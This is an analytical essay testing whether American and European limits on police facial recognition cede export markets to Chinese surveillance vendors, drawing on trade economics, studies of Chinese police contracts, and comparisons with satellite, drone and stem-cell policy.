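# Does restraint on AI at home cede ground to rivals? The evidence from facial recognition

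## The claim, and how facial recognition is sold and restricted

Facial recognition software compares images of faces to identify people or confirm their identity. Police use it to search for suspects, border officers use it to check travellers, and phone owners use it to unlock their screens. In 2019 American cities began to ban their police from using it. The next year several large American companies stopped selling it to police forces, and the European Union's AI Act later limited police use of live facial recognition in public places. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were selling surveillance systems to cities across the world. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, Greitens (2020) counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese platforms for policing and public security since 2008, most of them in the last few years of that period.

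Anyone who compares these two histories may suspect that the first caused part of the second. According to the race argument, which generalizes this suspicion, a country must not limit a technology, because a rival will then pull ahead. Politicians and companies now make the argument mostly about advanced AI, where many of the consequences still lie in the future. With facial recognition, both the limits and the exports go back years, so people can check the argument against the evidence.

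The argument contains five claims, and each depends on the one before it:

1. A limit at home shrinks the sales of home vendors, or the data they can learn from.
2. Home vendors weaken as a result.
3. The weakened vendors lose contracts abroad.
4. Vendors from the rival country win those contracts.
5. The rival's government gains political influence over the buyers.

Any link can fail while the others hold. A city council can ban a tool that its police hardly used, so vendors lose almost no sales. A vendor that loses police customers may still sell to airports, banks and federal agencies. An American company may lose a foreign contract to a Japanese or German firm, which is a commercial loss but no gain for China. And a Chinese company may win a contract that it would have won anyway. In November 2018 the Philippines agreed to let Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, help build a 12,000-camera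 public safety system. By Greitens's figures, a loan from a Chinese state bank covered 19.11 billion of the project's 20.31 billion pesos, or 94%. No American city had yet banned facial recognition, so such bans cannot have caused the deal. The sections below therefore test each link separately.

The whole chain is also less likely to hold than any single link. If each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold, the whole chain holds about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The effects can also shrink along the way. A ban that costs a vendor a twentieth of its revenue might cut its research budget by a smaller share, and its foreign contracts by a smaller share still. Defenders of the race argument can fairly reply that losses can compound. Replacing an installed system is expensive for a city, so a vendor that loses a contract early may never win it back.

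The best economic reason to take the early links seriously is the home-market effect, the tendency of firms with large demand at home to become strong exporters. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, suggest that this happens in China, where the government's own demand for surveillance appears to lead to exports. For the race argument to hold, lower police demand in the West must also reduce exports. It may, but that depends on how much of total home demand the limits removed, which evidence about Chinese expansion cannot show.

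### From a face to a contract

A facial recognition system first looks for a face in a photograph or video frame. It then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that a model computes from facial features, so that two pictures of the same person should yield similar lists. Finally, it compares templates and returns a similarity score. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, describes the same three steps and distinguishes two kinds of comparison. One-to-one matching compares a face with a single stored face, as when a phone checks its owner. One-to-many search compares it with a whole database. Castro (2020), testifying to Congress for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes bans, expressed the difference as "is this person who they say they are?" and "who is this person?"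 Most restrictions target one-to-many search.

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains that many systems return a ranked list of candidates whose scores are above a threshold. The choice of threshold strongly affects the results. Castro describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, used Amazon's service to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of mugshots. With the threshold set at 80%, the group got several false matches. Amazon recommends 99% for police work, and one of its executives said the 5% error rate would have dropped to zero at that setting.

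The company that writes the algorithm is often not the one that deals with the police. After Detroit officers wrongly arrested Robert Williams following a face search, Quartz traced the software to DataWorks Plus, a reseller with contracts in Chicago, New York and elsewhere. The algorithms came from NEC of Japan and Rank One Computing of Colorado. Other agencies deal with a developer directly. The Michigan State Police have a contract worth almost $15 million, running to June 2027, with the French company Idemia, according to the Atlas of Surveillance's *Michigan State Police* entry. The force's photo database holds 4 million mugshots and 41 million driver's licence and identity photos.

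Cameras are a separate business, in which the Chinese firms Hikvision and Dahua are prominent. The largest systems on sale are safe city systems, which package cameras, networks and software for a whole city or district. Greitens describes the core of such a system as a platform that combines criminal records, other government databases, camera feeds, and licence-plate and face matches, and sends the results to a command centre. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a 2019 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists crowd monitoring and social media monitoring among Huawei's safe city offerings.

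These packages make it hard to count who exports what. Greitens notes that one company usually provides the platform while others supply the layers around it, and that some cities reportedly mix Chinese and Western technology in one project. At the time, nobody had systematic data on which firm supplied which layer. A safe city counted as Chinese or Western may therefore include technology from the other.

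Most buyers are public bodies, such as police forces, interior ministries, city governments and border agencies, so legal limits on government use could seriously affect vendors. This is also why Castro urged Congress to fund federal agencies' adoption of the technology, arguing that an early government customer speeds up innovation.

### Four policies that people run together

At least four different policies are called "restrictions," and they push vendors' sales in different directions, though writers on the subject often treat them as one.

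The most familiar restrictions limit use at home. On 14 May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to bar its police and other departments from using facial recognition, by a vote of its Board of Supervisors (Mehrotra 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). The ban covers only city departments, so shops and federal agents in San Francisco may still scan people's faces.

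A company moratorium is a vendor's own decision to stop selling to some or all customers. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its Rekognition software. In May 2021 it extended the pause until further notice, Reuters reported (Dastin, 2021). Moratoria can be narrow. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that, when the FBI was found to be using Rekognition, Amazon said the pause had only ever covered police forces conducting criminal investigations. Company moratoria and legal limits on use together make up the domestic restraint that the race argument is about.

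Export controls limit what a country's firms may sell abroad. On 9 October 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 Chinese organisations to the US Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive American technology. A legal notice on Mondaq lists Hikvision, Dahua and the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu among them. The rule restricts those firms' American suppliers, but it does not stop Hikvision from selling cameras in Nairobi or American police from running face searches.

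Supplier exclusion bars a rival country's vendors from the home market. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve electronic equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, tightened its rules against a list of firms that included Hikvision. Models approved earlier stayed on sale, as the Washington think tank FDD (2026) complained. DroneXL (2026) reported that the commission closed this gap on 26 June 2026 for Hikvision, Dahua, Huawei and two other Chinese makers. Owners may keep using equipment they have already bought, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

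Each kind of restraint affects different sellers. When San Francisco bars its police from using facial recognition, every vendor, American or foreign, loses that customer. When Amazon withdraws, other vendors can still sell to the police. Detroit's software, for example, came from none of the companies that paused in 2020. When the FCC shuts out Hikvision, its competitors stand to gain orders because American buyers still want cameras. When the Commerce Department lists SenseTime, American suppliers of parts and software lose a Chinese customer but keep their sales at home.

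So evidence about one policy can mislead about another. If American vendors grew after 2019, city bans might still have hurt them, because they could have gained more from the exclusion of rival suppliers than they lost to the bans. If Hikvision lost ground abroad, the Entity List could explain that, and we would learn very little about whether San Francisco's ban hurt American firms. The effects are also hard to separate by date, since San Francisco's vote, the Entity List rule and the company moratoria all fell within about thirteen months.

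### Share, exports, influence, and the order of events

Supporters and critics of the race argument also switch between three measures of success. One is market share, the fraction of sales in a given market that goes to one vendor or one country's vendors. It means little unless the market is specified, because a firm with a fast-growing home market can raise its share of world sales without exporting more.

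Exports are sales to buyers in other countries. Prices are seldom public, so researchers count adoptions or deals instead. Greitens counts countries that have adopted a policing platform, so a city that only bought Hikvision cameras is left out. CSIS counts Huawei's safe city agreements, including memoranda of understanding, and a single agreement may cover an entire country or one private development. Beraja and colleagues count deals reported in company announcements and the news, including deals between private firms. By any of these methods, the number of exports could rise while their total value fell. A country has a comparative advantage in a product when that product makes up a larger share of its exports than of other countries' exports, so it can have one without being the largest exporter of that product.

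Influence is a government's ability to change what another government does, and a sale may bring none. Malta's safe city company worked with Huawei, but after public objections its director said that Huawei would not operate the equipment or have direct access to it, and that the data would stay in Malta. Influence may also come from other parts of a deal. If Beijing gained leverage in Manila from the Philippine project, the loan may account for more of it than the technology does.

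A restriction cannot have caused a sale that came before it, so the order of events matters. According to Stanford Rewired's *Data-Driven Diplomacy*, China's Ministry of Public Security called in 2015 for a video surveillance network covering the whole country, and Beraja and colleagues date a Huawei safe city deal in Laos to the same year. The United States has also expanded some public use since 2019. A federal rule that took effect in December 2025 extended face matching at the border to all non-citizens entering or leaving the country.

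| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | China's police ministry calls for a nationwide video surveillance network | Stanford Rewired |
| 2015 | Huawei makes a safe city deal in Laos | Beraja and colleagues |
| November 2018 | The Philippines agrees to a 12,000-camera system with Huawei | Greitens |
| 14 May 2019 | San Francisco passes the first US city ban on government use | Mehrotra |
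| 9 October 2019 | The US adds 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| June 2020 | IBM, Microsoft and Amazon end or pause sales to US police | Quartz |
| 18 May 2021 | Amazon extends its moratorium until further notice | Dastin |
| November 2022 | The FCC tightens its rules against listed Chinese equipment makers | FDD |
| 2 February 2025 | The EU's limits on live police use in public places begin to apply | AI Act |
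| 26 December 2025 | The US extends face matching to all non-citizens at the border | Congressional Research Service |
| 26 June 2026 | The FCC bars further imports of older Hikvision and Dahua models | DroneXL |

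## The case that restraint at home hands ground to rivals

The argument that restricting facial recognition cedes ground to rivals predates the first American ban. In April 2018, thirteen months before San Francisco's vote, Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what sort of regulation would fail to solve such problems. According to VentureBeat, Zuckerberg gave face recognition as his example. He said companies should obtain special consent before using it, but American firms had to remain able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors."

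Zuckerberg accepted a consent rule, which is a form of domestic restraint, but worried about anything much stricter. VentureBeat's reporter went further, concluding that if Congress hampered the technology, SenseTime and Megvii could use their early advantage to dominate it. As evidence of that advantage, the article cited a $600 million investment that valued SenseTime at $3 billion and a 2017 computer-vision contest in which Megvii had beaten Google, Facebook and Microsoft. If Chinese firms were already ahead by then, American restraint had not created their lead, though it could widen it.

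American vendors and their trade bodies mostly made a weaker argument. In June 2020 the International Biometrics + Identity Association (IBIA) commented on a draft bill in Congress that would have frozen new federal uses of facial recognition until agencies produced a series of reports. Biometric Update reported that the association warned the United States could lose its global leadership in a technology important to national security, and American companies could lose business. The association did not say which country would take over. The Security Industry Association, another trade body, opposed a separate moratorium bill that summer on grounds of safety and accuracy. Its statement, in Security Sales & Integration's *SIA Makes Case Against Federal Facial Recognition Ban*, does not mention foreign competition.

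The think tank CSIS argued against bans in a 2021 report on rules for facial recognition. It said that stopping the technology would mean stopping AI, which was "neither possible nor in the national interest." It wanted Congress to write national rules, because a patchwork of state and city laws would slow innovation and raise costs. One doorbell with facial recognition, for example, was on sale in most states but illegal to sell in one. CSIS also expected demand to keep growing whatever cities did, because people like the convenience. But if bans do little to stop people using the technology, they also take few sales away from vendors, which weakens the argument that bans help rivals.

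In 2021 Rank One Computing, the Colorado developer now known as ROC, warned that foreign adversaries were giving their companies billions of dollars and "unrestricted access to data" to win a technology race. But the company was asking Washington to end an exemption that let federal agencies buy foreign information technology despite the Buy American Act. That would be a mild form of supplier exclusion, and it has no bearing on whether a city should let its police run facial recognition searches.

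Clearview AI sells police a tool that searches for a face among pictures from the public internet. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told senators on 1 November 2023 that national security required "the United States to retain our lead in AI" (Ton-That 2023, *AI Insight Forum*). He did not mention China, and he welcomed regulation.

The most explicit version of this argument came later, from outside the industry. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage*, an article about economic research on Chinese vendors, warned that overly strong data protection could amount to "inadvertent anti-industrial policies" that would deprive young AI companies of data and might leave the United States far behind.

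Of these sources, only Zuckerberg and two publications predicted outright that the United States would fall behind. ROC blamed foreign subsidies, while IBIA and Clearview praised American leadership without saying who might take it over. This is only weak evidence of how seriously vendors took Chinese competition, since lobbyists choose arguments to suit their audience. It also has little bearing on whether restraint does hand ground to rivals.

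### Why sales at home might matter abroad

Economists can make a stronger case than these speakers did, starting with costs. Writing a face recognition algorithm costs about the same whether one police force uses it or a thousand do, and each extra copy costs almost nothing. Suppose a vendor spends $30 million a year on research and has 300 customers. Each customer must bring in $100,000 to cover the research. If bans take away 30 customers, each remaining customer must bring in about $111,000, so the vendor must charge more, earn less or cut research. A rival that spends the same amount and has 3,000 customers needs only $10,000 from each, so it can undercut the vendor in foreign tenders.

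In this made-up example, the vendor's research cost per customer was ten times the rival's before the bans and eleven times afterwards, so nearly all of the rival's advantage came from its own size. The argument is weaker in cases like this, because a ban makes a large difference only if it removes a large share of a vendor's customers or the two firms were close in size to begin with.

Scale is one of the standard explanations of why countries export what they do. Goldfarb and Trefler (2018), in *AI and International Trade*, list it with competition and the creation and spread of knowledge as fundamental to comparative advantage. They also count privacy law among the domestic regulations that affect trade in AI, so rules on the use of citizens' facial images could affect exports.

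Vendors also learn from seeing their systems used. CSIS notes that facial recognition often performs much worse in the field than in the laboratory because operators make mistakes and people behave unpredictably. A vendor with many live customers runs into these problems early and can fix them before it bids abroad.

Facial recognition algorithms also improve when developers can train them on many pictures of the same people from different angles and in different light, which street cameras supply. In China the police own most of those cameras. An August 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) quotes a founder of a leading Chinese AI firm: "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like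 us."

The firm can reuse that data, or an algorithm trained on it. In *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* (2022), a CSIS event transcript, Yuchtman explained that an algorithm trained to pick out a protester can also pick out a customer in a shop. Police work can therefore subsidize a commercial product without anyone intending it.

This channel may work differently in the United States. Clearview's pictures come from the internet, according to Ton-That, and Facebook's came from its users. A city that bars its police from searching faces leaves both collections intact, but a law requiring consent would affect both, which may be why Zuckerberg talked about consent and not police.

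The last step is the home-market effect, in which large demand at home leads to exports. The Swedish economist Staffan Linder proposed it in 1961, and Paul Krugman later worked out the theory. When a product has high fixed costs, firms do better to make it in one place, ideally where most of the buyers are, and ship it everywhere.

The effect is hard to test, because something else, such as a clever inventor, can raise both exports and home sales. *The More We Die, The More We Sell* (Costinot, Donaldson and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using predicted demand for medicines. A country's mix of ages and sexes predicts which diseases its people will die of, and therefore which drugs they will need, and no drug company can change that mix. In the study, countries with greater predicted demand for a drug exported more of it. Predicted demand was also more closely linked to exports than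 to imports, so countries tended to be net exporters of the drugs they needed most.

The theory also implies that a country that cuts its own demand for a product should expect to export less of it, but the effect is specific to that product. Ton-That told the senators that police use Clearview after a crime, and never in real time, whereas the safe city systems that Chinese firms sell abroad are largely built around live camera feeds. If American police mostly buy search tools for detectives, their orders may do little to prepare a vendor to sell a command centre to Nairobi, and banning those orders may do little harm to sales there.

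### What police contracts did for Chinese vendors

The best evidence for these mechanisms comes from two studies of China by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, joined by Andrew Kao on the second. Both match 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition with about three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. The researchers found 28,023 contracts between those firms and police or other public security bodies, and 1,095 of the firms had won at least one.

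To measure innovation, they counted the new software products and major upgrades that each firm registered with the industry ministry, as the ministry requires. The count seems complete, since it included all 103 releases listed in Megvii's prospectus for its share sale. Sorting the products by customer was harder. The researchers labelled 13,000 by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest into commercial, government and general software, with a median accuracy of 72%.

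The 2022 study asked what access to government data does for a firm. Comparing contract winners with losers would not answer that, because winners may simply be better firms, and a contract also brings money and connections. So Beraja and colleagues compared winners of police contracts with one another. They could not see what data changed hands, and used cameras as a stand-in. If a firm's first police contract came from a prefecture (a district roughly the size of a large county or city region) with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, they called the contract data-rich. Otherwise they called it data-scarce. Then they estimated this equation:

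yᵢₜ = Σ β₁T (Tᵢₜ × Dataᵢ) + Σ β₂T Tᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the number of commercial products firm i had released by half-year t. T marks the number of half-years between t and the firm's first police contract, and Data is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 if not. The γ term accounts for anything permanent about the firm, α accounts for anything that affected the whole industry at the time, such as a new subsidy, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest is β₁, the extra output of firms with data-rich contracts compared with firms with data-scarce ones.

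One year after their contracts, firms with data-rich contracts had released about one more commercial product than the others. After three years the gap was 1.9 products, or 20% of what firms had produced before their contracts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9. The two groups had followed similar paths before the contracts. Firms with data-rich contracts also produced more government software, so the work for the police did not displace their commercial products.

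The firms that won data-rich contracts were not typical, as they had more capital on average ($35 million against $20 million) and more products. More firms bid for these contracts, and they bid lower, which suggests they saw value in the data. The researchers therefore controlled for each firm's age, capital, funding and past output, and for the size of the contract and the wealth of the prefecture. They also dropped contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and then contracts from firms' home provinces. None of this changed the result much. It also held when they allowed for differences in how well firms could already manage large datasets, so they credit much of the gain to the data itself and less to practice in handling it.

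The second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines why the police were buying facial recognition. It covers 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database of events drawn from news reports. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread), police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

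Some third factor, such as a local boom, might have driven both. To rule that out, the researchers used thunder and heavy rain, which affect whether people gather but have no obvious link to police budgets. They found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38, when they considered only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from protests elsewhere on the same day.

The purchases seem to have curbed unrest. In places where police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no such effect.

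The results for vendors bear most directly on the race argument. The researchers called a police contract politically motivated if the prefecture had seen above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after their first such contract, firms had released about ten more products than firms without contracts, and about half of the additional products were commercial. The researchers also compared these firms with others whose first contract came from a non-police body in an equally restless place.

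| Comparison | Time after first contract | Extra commercial products | Extra government products | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-rich against data-scarce police contract | 3 years | 1.9 | 2.9 | Beraja and colleagues, 2022 |
| Data-scarce police contract against the firm's own earlier output | 3 years | 5.8 | 5.6 | Beraja and colleagues, 2022 |
| Police contract after unrest against no contract | 2 years | 5.1 | 3.5 | Beraja and colleagues, 2023 |
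| Police contract after unrest against another body's contract after unrest | 2 years | 5.5 | 2.2 | Beraja and colleagues, 2023 |
| The same, allowing for firm size and contract value | 2 years | 2.0 | −0.1 | Beraja and colleagues, 2023 |

In the last row, which allows for the size of the firm and the value of the contract, the advantage of a police contract over another government contract shrinks by more than half, and the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. They reply that this control removes too much, because money is one of the ways a contract helps. When they used the weather to define which places were restless, a smaller advantage of about 1.6 commercial products remained under the same control. The safest reading is that government contracts of any kind helped these firms, and that police contracts probably helped them more.

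The gains did not seem to come at other vendors' expense. Firms without contracts did no worse when a neighbour or sister company won one, and on some measures they did better. The researchers could not check whether facial recognition drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI. Bombardini (2021), an outside economist who responded to an early version of the data study in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, praised its data collection. She credited the study and its companion paper with being the first to show that government purchases of AI spill over into commercial products.

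The finding closest to the race argument is about exports. The researchers found 176 export deals by the 7,837 firms in company announcements, news reports and a Carnegie Endowment bibliography on surveillance technology. Firms whose first contract came from the police in a place with unrest were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than firms whose first contract there came from another body, a difference the researchers describe as a tripling.

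The estimate is fragile, though, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from close to zero to about 7 points. Only 1% of the firms that won politically motivated police contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021, which would be about a dozen firms at most. A rise of more than 3 points is also hard to reconcile with that 1% total. The mismatch probably arises because the researchers gave more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, so a few big groups could move the result. The study supports the idea that police demand at home helps firms sell abroad, but it doesn't establish how much.

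### From Chinese contracts to American bans

Both studies compare Chinese firms with other Chinese firms, and neither includes a ban or an American vendor. Using the results to argue against domestic restraint requires assuming that the effect also works in reverse. If winning a contract adds about five commercial products in two years, then losing one should take away about as many. That is a fair first guess, and the home-market effect gives a reason for it.

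But the researchers measured only the first contract, because later contracts depend on how well the first one went. Chinese firms that won any police work averaged 25.6 contracts each. For an established vendor, the loss of one city out of dozens should be much smaller than the gain from a first contract, but a ban might deprive a start-up of its first contract. The studies therefore suggest that restraint would do the most harm to young firms with few other customers, which is a narrower claim than Zuckerberg's.

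The kind of restraint matters too. Harvard Magazine took the research as a warning about data protection. In the table, the extra data accounted for 1.9 commercial products over three years, while firms gained about 5.8 after a contract that brought relatively little data. The larger figure is less certain because the estimate includes no firms that never won a police contract. Even so, it suggests that a privacy rule that let vendors keep police contracts but not the images would harm them less than a ban on police contracts.

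A harder problem for the race argument is that San Francisco cannot change how much facial recognition the Chinese police buy. The studies help explain a Chinese lead, but by themselves they give no reason to think lifting the bans would close it.

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that a country must create its own demand to match China's, and that a ban rules this out. Democracies have created such demand before. Beraja and colleagues cite the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which helped create the internet, and the Israeli military's support for high technology. On this view, restraint loses the sales a bolder policy would have produced, as well as those vendors actually lost. The lost sales could be large, but only if governments would otherwise have bought on something like the Chinese scale.

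The researchers have been more careful than the people who cite them. In their 2022 paper, they ask whether societies with weaker privacy norms might have a comparative advantage in AI, but leave the question open. In later work on exports, Beraja and colleagues say China's advantage could come partly from government demand, industrial policy and government data, without separating the effects of the three. In *AI-tocracy*, they say they do not see China's AI innovation as rooted primarily in repression.

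The policy advice of Beraja, Kao and colleagues also points away from looser rules at home. In *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI* (2022), a short brief for the Brookings Institution, they urged policymakers to model the regulation of trade in AI on the rules for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses, and called for international standards. This advice supports export controls, which a government could adopt while keeping every domestic limit in place.

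### Satellites, drones and stem cells

Other industries offer a more direct test, because American firms or scientists there faced limits that foreigners did not. Satellites are the best-known example. In 1998, after two American manufacturers had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches, Congress voted to classify commercial satellites as munitions. From March 1999 the State Department licensed their export as it did weapons. By most industry counts, which differ in what they include, the American share of commercial satellite sales fell from above 60% in the late 1990s to half or less within a decade. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbies for the manufacturers, estimated in 2012 that the rules had cost American firms $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009.

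Part of that loss had other causes, such as telecoms companies cutting their orders after the crash of 2000 and 2001. But a crash hurts every seller, so by itself it would not explain why the American share fell. European manufacturers gained much of the share that American companies lost, and one of them advertised satellites without American parts, which its customers could launch on Chinese rockets. Congress changed course in 2012, and most commercial satellites left the munitions list two years later.

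Armed drones fit the race argument better, because China won that market. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting countries to limit the spread of missiles, the United States refused most requests for large armed drones. China does not belong to the regime. Al Jazeera reported in January 2023, using figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that China had delivered 282 combat drones to 17 countries over the previous decade, while the United States had delivered 12, all to Britain and France. China's customers included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both longstanding buyers of American weapons. The United States loosened its export policy in 2020.

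These two cases show that foreign buyers will go elsewhere when an American seller cannot deliver, and that they sometimes go to a Chinese firm. But both limits were export controls, which blocked the foreign sale directly. A ban on police use of facial recognition in San Francisco leaves a Californian vendor free to sell in Riyadh, and the vendor would lose the Riyadh contract only if the ban made its product worse or more expensive. The satellite and drone cases are therefore better evidence against stopping Western firms from selling surveillance AI abroad than against limiting its use at home.

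Research on human embryonic stem cells is a closer parallel, since that limit did apply at home. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private money. *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, used citations to compare how much American and foreign scientists built on earlier discoveries before and after the decision. It estimated that American output fell 35 to 40% short of what would otherwise have been expected.

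Most of that shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and then it shrank. Scientists at elite American universities and Americans who worked with partners abroad led the recovery. Private donors and some states also funded research that the federal government would not. In 2004, for example, California voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research.

A domestic limit can set a country back quickly and substantially, as proponents of the race argument predict. In this case, the damage faded while the limit was still in force, because the people it affected found other funding and partners. Weaker institutions struggled more, as small vendors might under a ban. A similar recovery in facial recognition would depend on vendors replacing the police customers they lost.

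## The case that restraint costs little, or pays

Opponents of the race argument make two different claims, often together. The first is that restraint costs little, because foreign buyers choose for reasons unrelated to what San Francisco allows its police to do, and Western vendors therefore lose few sales abroad. The second is that restraint pays, because rules at home build trust in the technology and give democratic suppliers something better to sell. The first claim requires evidence only that foreign contracts would have gone the same way without restraint, while the second requires evidence of buyers who chose a vendor because of the rules it operates under.

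### What foreign buyers choose on

Greitens found that countries of strategic importance to Beijing were more likely to adopt Chinese policing platforms, but so were countries with high crime rates. The buyers are often mayors, provincial governors or heads of public safety, who need to show less crime and more investment, sometimes before the next election. Greitens argues that this pressure may favour China's closed, ready-made systems, because a city can get them running sooner than the open systems Washington prefers. The Philippine project, for example, had targets of 15% less crime and a 25% improvement in response time.

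Later work also focuses on the buyers. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), which draws mainly on Kenya, criticises earlier research for studying the ambitions of Chinese suppliers and neglecting African governments' reasons for buying. Hicks (2022), in *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, reviewed existing reports and found no reports of the Chinese state pressing developing countries to adopt the technology.

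Financing may matter more than any feature of the product. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published a survey of smart city surveillance in 11 African countries. The countries had spent more than $2 billion on face recognition and car tracking, typically with soft loans, which carry easier terms than commercial ones, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). Chinese companies supplied all 11, Nyabiage reported in the South China Morning Post. ADF Magazine, a US military publication, quotes the researchers as saying the loans are conditional on buying Chinese technology and services.

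The Philippine contract shows the disadvantage a vendor faces without a bank behind it. After the Chinese loan, Manila had to find about 1.2 billion pesos for a project costing 20.3 billion. If a rival had offered the same system at half the price but without a loan, Manila would have needed about 10.2 billion up front, more than eight times as much. Manila has to repay the loan, but an official with a crime target to meet may not worry much about later budgets. American technology was also available. Greitens cites media reports of IBM smart city projects in three Philippine cities.

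Politics also influences some buyers. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy facial recognition from Chinese firms than from American ones, especially in years of unrest, according to Biometric Update's *Scholars propose unified global regulations on facial recognition*. Greitens, by contrast, found little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its use of Chinese platforms, which had reached France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia. Both findings can be right, because Greitens counted adopting countries and Beraja and colleagues counted deals. For example, a democracy that bought one system from Huawei and ten from American firms would count as an adopter of Chinese platforms in her data, even though most of its deals in theirs would be with American firms.

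The claim that restraint does little harm to American vendors is weakest when buyers choose on price, because the race argument predicts that lost sales at home will push a vendor's prices up. Loans and political sympathies, which also influence buyers, don't depend on how many American police forces a vendor serves. Some offers are also too low for any ordinary competitor to match. *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022) reports that Chinese firms have discounted equipment or given it away across Latin America, and that in 2017 Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras with facial recognition. A few more police contracts in California would hardly have let an American vendor match a free offer, though a home market as large as China's might have.

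### Sales that the limits leave alone

Restraint also costs little if the restricted uses were always a small part of the business. When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke about facial recognition at the Brookings Institution in December 2018, most of his examples did not involve policing. An Australian bank was testing cash machines that recognize the customer, Delta Air Lines was using the technology to check in bags, and Subaru had a car that adjusted the seat for whoever sat down.

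Smith's examples show variety but not revenue, though, and vendors differ greatly in how much they depend on the police. Microsoft could probably lose every police customer for facial recognition without investors noticing. Clearview built its product for the police, and a national ban on police searches could put it out of business. So restraint may cost the industry little but still ruin particular firms, some of which might have become exporters in the next decade.

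European vendors can also keep selling foreign customers the systems they may not sell at home. The AI Act's prohibitions apply only to systems sold or used inside the EU, which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch called a dangerous loophole in February 2025. In June 2026, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, still listed such exports among the problems to be addressed.

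The two claims begin to conflict if European firms export systems that their own governments consider intolerable. Restraint at home then costs the firms less, but they no longer offer the world a democratic alternative. Buyers may also wonder why the seller's own country forbids the product.

### Smith's race to the bottom

According to the transcript of Smith's appearance at Brookings, *Facial Recognition* (2018), Microsoft had turned down deals because it worried that the buyers would put people's rights at risk. Smith feared that less careful companies would take such deals and capture the market, leaving the others to choose between responsibility and market share. He called this a "race to the bottom" and wanted legislators to pass a law in 2019 setting minimum standards.

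Suppose two vendors can each win a $10 million contract from a police force that will misuse the product. Each sale makes the public warier and costs each vendor $8 million in other business. If neither sells, nothing changes. If only one sells, it gains $2 million and the other loses $8 million. If both sell, each loses $6 million. Whatever the other vendor does, selling leaves a vendor $2 million better off than refusing. So both sell, and both end up worse off than if a law had banned the sales.

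The law works only if it binds everyone who might take the contract. A federal law would do so inside the United States, but in a tender in Nairobi it would bind the American bidder at most. The responsible firm would then lose the sale to somebody else, as the race argument predicts. Smith's case for a law and Zuckerberg's fear of one rest on the same logic, applied to different markets.

Smith called for rules short of a ban. He wanted vendors to explain what their systems can and cannot do and to let outsiders test them for accuracy and bias, and he wanted trained people to review matches before important decisions. Such rules would have suited Microsoft, whose algorithms had come at or near the top in a federal test of 45 companies published the month before. Smith told the audience about the result to show that being behind was not Microsoft's reason for seeking regulation.

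Five months later, after San Francisco's vote, Xu Li, chief executive of the Chinese rival SenseTime, made much the same argument. He urged governments to regulate facial recognition instead of restricting it, and called regulation crucial to wider adoption, according to Biometric Update's *Opinions roll in on whether to ban, regulate, or hardly regulate*. He was launching 11 new products the day he made these remarks. By October the company was on the US Entity List. A vendor's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it offers a democratic alternative.

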